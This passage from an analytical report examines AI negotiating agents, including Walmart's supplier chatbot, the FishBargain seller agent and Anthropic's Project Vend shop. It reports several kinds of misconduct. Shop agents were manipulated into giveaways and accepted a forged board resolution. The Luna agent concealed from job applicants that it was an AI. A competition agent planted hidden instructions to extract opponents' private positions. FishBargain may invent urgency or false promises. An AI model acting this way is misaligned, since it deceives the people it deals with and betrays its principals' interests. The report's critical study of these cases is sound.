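A good price also does not guarantee a good purchase. One agent correctly worked out its principal's taste from a short interview, but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned because it did not know he had it. This mistake cannot happen in a laboratory game, where the researchers tell the agent exactly what everything is worth to its principal.

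### What employees and small stakes can show

Forty-six percent of the participants said they would pay for a similar service. They were volunteers from the company that makes both models and were presumably more comfortable with AI than most people, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to what the public would think.

The price gap does not depend much on who volunteered, because models were assigned at random, but it may depend on the setting. Participants were spending money the company had given them and trading with colleagues, and one told his agent he wanted people to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". With strangers and larger sums, sellers might press harder and the gap could widen. On the other hand, second-hand goods in an office have no clear market price, which leaves more room for haggling than a new phone does.

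Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding that people do better with Opus, because it sells both models and charges more for Opus, the stronger one. But outside researchers have found similar results. DeepSeek-R1 did better than weaker models in the haggling over cars and properties, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini in the supply contract negotiations.

The results for employees with Haiku are not a good guide to how people with no AI would fare, because a weak agent and an unaided person fail in different ways. Haiku could keep writing polite messages indefinitely, but it let buyers talk down its prices. A person knows which snowboard she already owns and can drop out when a deal feels wrong, but she may not bother to answer ten messages about a $12 lamp. *Project Deal* had no market in which the employees haggled for themselves, so it cannot show whether Haiku did better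 or worse than they would have.

Results were also mixed when people bargained against AI agents. People did about as well as GPT-5.4 in Osaka but worse than GPT-5 in the property sale.

### Advice, coaching and delegation

There are options between an unaided person and a fully independent agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the chip game with three kinds of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

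People played in groups of three. Each group played one game with each kind of help, in random order, and players could choose each turn whether to use it. Their bonus depended on how much they gained. The researchers compared the results with those of unaided players in the earlier experiment by Qian and colleagues.

| Help available | Group's share of the greatest possible gain | Players who would choose it again |
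|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

Players liked the Advisor best, although it hardly improved their results. Many said it helped them while leaving them in control. Groups gained most when they could use the Delegate, but only 19% of players would have chosen it again.

The Delegate's advantage over unaided people is uncertain. The p-value was 0.03, but it rose to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. The unaided players also came from an earlier experiment. Zhu and colleagues report that the pay rates were identical, but the unaided players received a base payment of $4 for a half-hour session with two games, while the players who had help received $10 for nearly an hour with three. The comparison between the Delegate and Advisor games, which showed a gap of almost eight percentage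 points, avoids the problem of separate groups because the same people played both.

Even so, it is unclear why the Advisor helped so little. The researchers think people edited or ignored its more ambitious suggestions. Players asked the Advisor for help with 55% of their offers and sent 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so it wrote about 39% of all offers. The Delegate wrote about 49%. That ten-point difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in results, unless the suggestions people rejected were the most valuable ones.

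People had little reason to trust the Delegate, since the researchers deliberately did not tell them how good it was. It may not have been much better than they were. In simulations with three copies of the model, it achieved 59.5% of the possible gain, compared with 53.7% for people. The researchers call this superhuman, but if the margins they give for each figure (2.4 percentage points) are standard errors, the difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual threshold.

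The experiment also suggests that people who bargain for themselves can benefit when others use an AI. In the Delegate games, players who never used the Delegate to make an offer earned 21.8% of the greatest possible group gain, compared with 20.1% for those who did and 17.9% for players in the unaided groups. The Delegate tended to propose larger trades than people did, and whoever accepted them gained more. Zhu and colleagues estimate that about half of the total benefit went to people who had not used the Delegate.

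This result is not statistically significant after correction, and because players chose whether to delegate, those who did not may have been better at the game. But there is no sign that dealing with other people's agents hurt them. In this game a larger trade can benefit both sides, and the Delegate kept slightly less per trade for its own user than people kept for themselves. Non-users might fare worse against an agent instructed to keep more.

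## Negotiating software in company use

Staff at large companies don't have time to negotiate with most suppliers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, procurement departments normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, typically a fifth of the total, which receive about 80% of the spending. The rest usually get standard terms that they can accept or reject. Walmart now has a chatbot negotiate with many of these smaller suppliers.

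### How Walmart's chatbot negotiates

The chatbot comes from Pactum, whose co-founder Martin Rand got the idea from a negotiation course at Harvard (Fortune, 2021). Before a chat, Walmart's buyers and the managers who need the goods choose which suppliers to approach and what the chatbot may trade. They might let it offer earlier payment in return for a lower price, or offer the supplier a chance to sell Walmart more of its products. They might also let it replace Walmart's right to end the contract at any time with a promise of 60 days' written notice. The chatbot then presents the options, without the buyer's involvement, to a person at the supplier, who can accept one or make a counteroffer.

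For example, a small firm might charge Walmart $100,000 a year to repair shopping carts and wait 30 days for payment. The chatbot might ask for a 3% discount and offer to pay after ten days instead. If the owner offers only 2%, the software checks her offer against limits that Walmart set in advance. Pactum tells customers that they can set different limits for each region or type of purchase, and that anything outside the limits goes to their own staff.

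These limits make the system very different from a general chatbot. MIT Sloan Management Review describes its outcomes as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules determine what it will accept. According to Human Progress, Pactum's language models analyse a purchase request and earlier requests like it, but they do not write new contract clauses. A supplier should therefore be unable to talk the software into an absurd deal like the one a visitor got from GPT-3.5 when it was selling a car.

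Companies differ in how much they let negotiating software decide. According to MIT CTL, Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, a person still approves the final agreement.

### What Walmart reports

Walmart first tested the chatbot in Canada. According to ASCM, an association for supply chain professionals, the pilot covered goods and services Walmart uses itself, such as carts, fleet services and store equipment. Remko van Hoek, Mary Lacity, Walmart's Michael DeWitt and colleagues described the pilot in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), and Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) relays the main results. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and extended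 its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

Later figures for savings are higher. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* quotes a figure of 3% from a company press release, and MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10%.

| | Canadian pilot | Press release quoted by PYMNTS | MIT Sloan Management Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who agreed | 64% | 68% | not given |
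| Average saving | 1.5% | 3% | 7–10% |
| Suppliers who found the chatbot easy to use | not given | 83% | 67% |
| Suppliers who liked being able to counteroffer | not given | not given | 83% |

The chatbot may have become a better negotiator, but Walmart also added countries and moved from the smallest suppliers to medium-sized ones, whose prices may have had more room to fall. None of the three sources explains how Walmart calculated savings. If the pilot's 1.5% saving covers only the suppliers who agreed, and their contracts were about as large as the others', Walmart saved just under 1% of what it spent with the whole group.

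The rate of agreement is also uncertain. Talking Logistics gives the 64% as a share of the suppliers Walmart invited, while ASCM gives it as a share of those who took part. The difference could be large, since 63% of contacted suppliers start a negotiation, according to Pactum's website. If 64% of those agreed, the chatbot would have reached a deal with only about 40% of the suppliers it contacted.

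Pactum also advertises a median gain of 30 payment days, counting only the suppliers who improved their terms. If half of a company's suppliers granted 30 more days and the other half granted none, the advertised median would still be 30.

Longer payment terms cost suppliers money too. If the cart repairer borrows at 10% a year, waiting 20 more days for each payment costs her about $550 a year, more than a third of the $1,500 she would lose from a 1.5% discount. Walmart published an average of 35 days but not how long suppliers had waited before, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the pilot.

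### What suppliers thought of it

Three quarters of suppliers preferred negotiating with the chatbot to negotiating with a person, according to PYMNTS's summary of Bloomberg's report. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that most of the smaller suppliers welcomed their first chance to negotiate with Walmart. Their approval may therefore come as much from being able to negotiate as from doing so with software.

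The press release says 83% of surveyed suppliers found the chatbot easy to use, but MIT Sloan Management Review reports 67% and says 83% was the share who liked making counteroffers. The press release may have matched the 83% figure to the wrong question.

Ease of use is also only a small part of subjective value. A supplier can find a chat simple and still resent the terms. In experiments by Herold and colleagues, a competitive chatbot won larger discounts, but suppliers trusted it less. Walmart's published results do not show how suppliers rated the outcome or the relationship, or whether those who refused a deal answered the survey.

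### How much of the surplus is a 3% saving?

Suppose the chatbot persuades the cart repairer to lower her price from $100,000 to $97,000. If she would have accepted as little as $96,000, and Walmart could have hired another firm for $101,000, the surplus is $5,000. Walmart's share rises from $1,000 to $4,000, so a 3% price cut moves 60% of the surplus from the repairer to Walmart.

Now suppose she has idle staff and would have accepted $70,000, while the next firm would have charged Walmart $130,000. The surplus is $60,000, so the same discount raises Walmart's share only from 50% to 55%. The two cases have identical invoices and differ only in the reservation values.

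Earlier payment offsets part of the repairer's loss. If Walmart pays after ten days instead of 30, and she borrows at 15%, the change is worth about $800 a year to her. If Walmart can borrow at 4%, the change costs it about $210 a year. Earlier payment therefore adds almost $600 to the surplus and leaves her about $2,200 worse off than before, instead of $3,000. A company that reports only the discount overstates her loss and omits the value created by paying earlier.

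Most suppliers in the pilot presumably already had a contract, which also affects the consequences of refusing. If the old terms stay in force, a supplier that refuses keeps its business with Walmart and no surplus is lost. The 36% who did not agree are then not comparable to the people in laboratory experiments who went home with nothing. But a small firm that depends on Walmart may agree to a discount it would otherwise refuse because it fears losing the contract later.

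The records also lack a good comparison group. Walmart previously gave most of these suppliers standard terms, so the savings are measured against no negotiation at all. An email offering every supplier faster payment for 3% off might have saved as much. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart International gained at least 5% over traditional negotiations on more than $7 billion of spending, but that figure covers automated negotiations in general, including online auctions with up to 150 bidding suppliers. Walmart could measure the chatbot's effect by randomly assigning suppliers to the chatbot, a human buyer or a fixed offer by email.

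Walmart also chose which suppliers negotiated with the chatbot, and according to ASCM, it picked the Canadian suppliers partly because it already had accurate data on their payment terms. That is sensible for a pilot, but it may have led Walmart to select contracts where it could see room for improvement.

Many of the figures come from people with a stake in them. DeWitt, who co-wrote the 2022 article, is Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, and Pactum sells the software. At Genuine Cable Group, a smaller American company that was preparing its own chatbot, the software provider takes its fee from the savings, so it would earn more under a generous definition of "saving". The figures may still be accurate, but an outside researcher with access to the contracts could judge them better.

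Such a researcher could also look for deception. Pactum records every offer and counteroffer, and its customers know what they authorised the software to concede. Comparing the two would show whether the software ever called an offer final when it was authorised to concede more. The published accounts of Walmart's system do not report such a check.

### Haggling with an online shop

Nibble negotiates with online shoppers much as Pactum's chatbot negotiates with suppliers. RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?* describes a "Negotiate Price" button below the usual add-to-basket button. A shopper who clicks it can bargain for a discount or free delivery, and may have to do something in return, such as buy a second item, finish the purchase within a set time or provide an email address. The retailer sets the bot's limits.

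That limit seems to hold. When Nibble attracted attention on social media, Fortune (2024) reported that shoppers who couldn't trick it competed to get the biggest discount. The magazine contrasted this with Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a customer a discount without authorisation. A Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. Retailers therefore have a strong reason not to let the language model set the price.

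The most detailed results come from one retailer, Industry West. It told Digital Commerce 360 that 28% of shoppers who started a negotiation reached an agreement and 11% of those went on to buy, so about 3% of negotiations ended in a sale. Laboratory negotiations end at the agreement, so they don't measure whether people then buy. Some of the shoppers who agreed on a price but didn't buy may have wanted to find out the lowest price before looking elsewhere.

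Shoppers who reached an agreement got an average discount below both the 20% that Industry West offered in a pop-up and the maximum it had authorised. The company did not disclose the maximum, but said it was more than 20% for some products. This maximum gives some information about the retailer's reservation value, which is unusual for a deployed system. Industry West was willing to sell at the maximum discount, and possibly at a larger one, so the average shopper could have paid less.

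It's unclear whether the bot earned Industry West any money. Some shoppers may buy only because of the discount, but others who would have paid full price may click the button out of curiosity and get a discount anyway. To measure the net effect, the retailer would have to show the button to a random half of its visitors and compare profits between the two halves. Neither Nibble nor Industry West appears to have published such a test.

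Some customers dislike having to bargain. In 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount*, a reporter describes trying to haggle over a light fixture and calls Nibble one of the worst uses of a chatbot he had seen. One reporter's irritation is weak evidence, but a retailer that counts only completed sales would not detect such reactions.

### An agent for second-hand sellers

On Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, the sellers are mostly individuals who may be at work when a buyer asks for a lower price. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers for them. It first works out what price the buyer is offering, even from a message like "How about 20% off?" It then considers what the buyer might do next and chooses an action, such as a counteroffer or a refusal. If it needs a new price, it draws one at random from a range that depends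 on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's minimum. A language model then writes the reply.

The agent also picks a persuasive technique at random for each turn. It may praise the item, compare it with others on the market, joke or complain, promise good after-sales service, offer gifts or free shipping, or warn that the item may sell out soon. Random choice keeps the replies from becoming repetitive, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone else wants the item. The published design has no separate step to check that a warning is true or that the seller is willing to pay for shipping before the agent sends its reply. The agent could therefore invent urgency or make a promise that the seller won't keep. Kong and colleagues do not report how often either happens.

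They tested the full agent against a plain language model and against versions with one added component. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each conversation ended in a sale and at what price.

| Version | Conversations ending in a sale | Position of the price between the seller's minimum (0%) and the listed price (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price reading only | 68.2% | 14.9% |
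| With persuasive techniques only | 59.6% | 9.6% |
| Full agent | 69.3% | 15.4% |

The component for reading prices correctly achieved, on its own, about nine tenths of the full agent's gain in completed sales and slightly more than nine tenths of its gain in price. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from some of the same Alibaba team, accordingly tests whether agents can keep track of what buyers want over a long conversation.

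The price measure is easy to misread. Kong and colleagues write that a higher value means a better result for the buyer, but their formula gives the reverse:

(deal price − seller's minimum) / (listed price − seller's minimum).

For a camera listed at 1,000 yuan with a minimum of 800, the plain model's average corresponds to 810 yuan and the full agent's to 831. Both prices are close to the minimum, but the seller's share of the surplus also depends on the most the buyer would have paid. At 831 yuan, the seller got 62% of the surplus if the buyer would have paid up to 850, and 15% if the buyer would have paid up to 1,000.

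Thousands of Xianyu sellers have tried the agent, and Kong and colleagues conclude that it helps sellers make more deals. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the agent beats simpler versions of itself when GPT-4o is the judge. The experiment did not include human sellers, and Kong and colleagues do not explain who or what played the buyers. The agent could easily sell more than a human owner because it can reply while the owner is asleep, even if it bargains worse. Alibaba could measure the agent's effect on sales by giving it to a random selection of sellers and comparing their sales with everyone else's.

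### Claude behind the counter

The companies behind these systems fixed the price limits in advance. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which the company gave a language model much more freedom. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was told to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs handled the deliveries and acted as the wholesaler. According to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), the first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

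The customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, soon found that they could get concessions from Claudius by asking. It handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount. When an employee questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it brought them back within days.

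Claudius also priced metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Vedomosti points out that the first version of the shop had no inventory system where Claudius could look up what it had paid. A seller can't work out its reservation value, the lowest price it should accept, without knowing its costs.

Claudius also missed a profitable sale. Someone offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost about $15 online. Claudius promised to keep the request in mind, and the shop missed a possible profit of about $85 before delivery costs.

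In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 (*Project Vend*, 2025). Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect money before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. As a result, customers faced higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

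A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as Claudius's chief executive. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop gave three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, and credits the required checks more than Cash's supervision.

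The two phases are not a controlled comparison, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions with no clean break between the phases, and its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. Some had moved on to other tricks, including one who nearly got the agents to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which is illegal under American law.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a Claudius shop in mid-November 2025. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", according to their account in To Vima. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 in three weeks. Cash's supervision did not help, because the reporters forged a board resolution that both agents accepted.

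These customers were trying to break the system, as Anthropic wanted. Ordinary shoppers would probably have got less out of it. But a shop on the open internet would attract some people like the reporters, and a few of them would be enough to take all its stock. Anthropic attributes much of the weakness to training that makes models eager to help. The same eagerness could hurt a person whose agent deals with a determined stranger.

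Andon Labs has since put Claude in charge of a real shop in San Francisco under the name Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Rent alone is $7,500, so the loss is poor evidence of how well Luna bargains. When hiring, Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, and explained to Andon Labs that doing so would probably put off good candidates. Dvorak and colleagues' results suggest that AI agents may have a similar reason to conceal what they are when bargaining, since people offered less when they knew they were dealing with an AI.

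### Loyalty to a client and fairness to the other side

Anthropic is considering how Claude should behave when it bargains for a client. In October 2026 the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, who said Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a fair outcome. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the other side. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, so the details rest on the Financial Times's sources.

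The company is reportedly considering how often an agent should check with the person it represents. Project Deal's agents did not check at all, and one bought a snowboard for someone who already had the same one. Checking often would prevent some of these mistakes, but would also use up the time people hoped to save.

Anthropic also wants agents to judge whether other AI systems are reliable without becoming paranoid. Agents have some reason to be suspicious. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that one successful agent in the prompt-writing competition planted instructions in its messages to trick opponents into revealing their private positions.

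How hard an agent should press is a question of values as well as profit. Ruthlessness may not gain a client much. When Anthropic's employees had agents swap books in September, those with ruthless instructions did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Realtid. The researchers also looked at rules for human agents, such as the requirement that American stockbrokers seek the best available price for a client. They suggested that AI agents might need certification along similar lines, as well as a test of whether an agent has understood what its client wants.

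NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* also describes the idea of a digitally signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares it to a power of attorney. It would let an individual set limits like those Walmart sets for its chatbot, and the other side could check that an offer was genuine. But if the document included the most the user would pay, a seller's agent could aim for that amount, as sellers did in *The Automated but Risky Game*. The other side would therefore need a way to confirm that an offer is authorised without seeing the user's limit.
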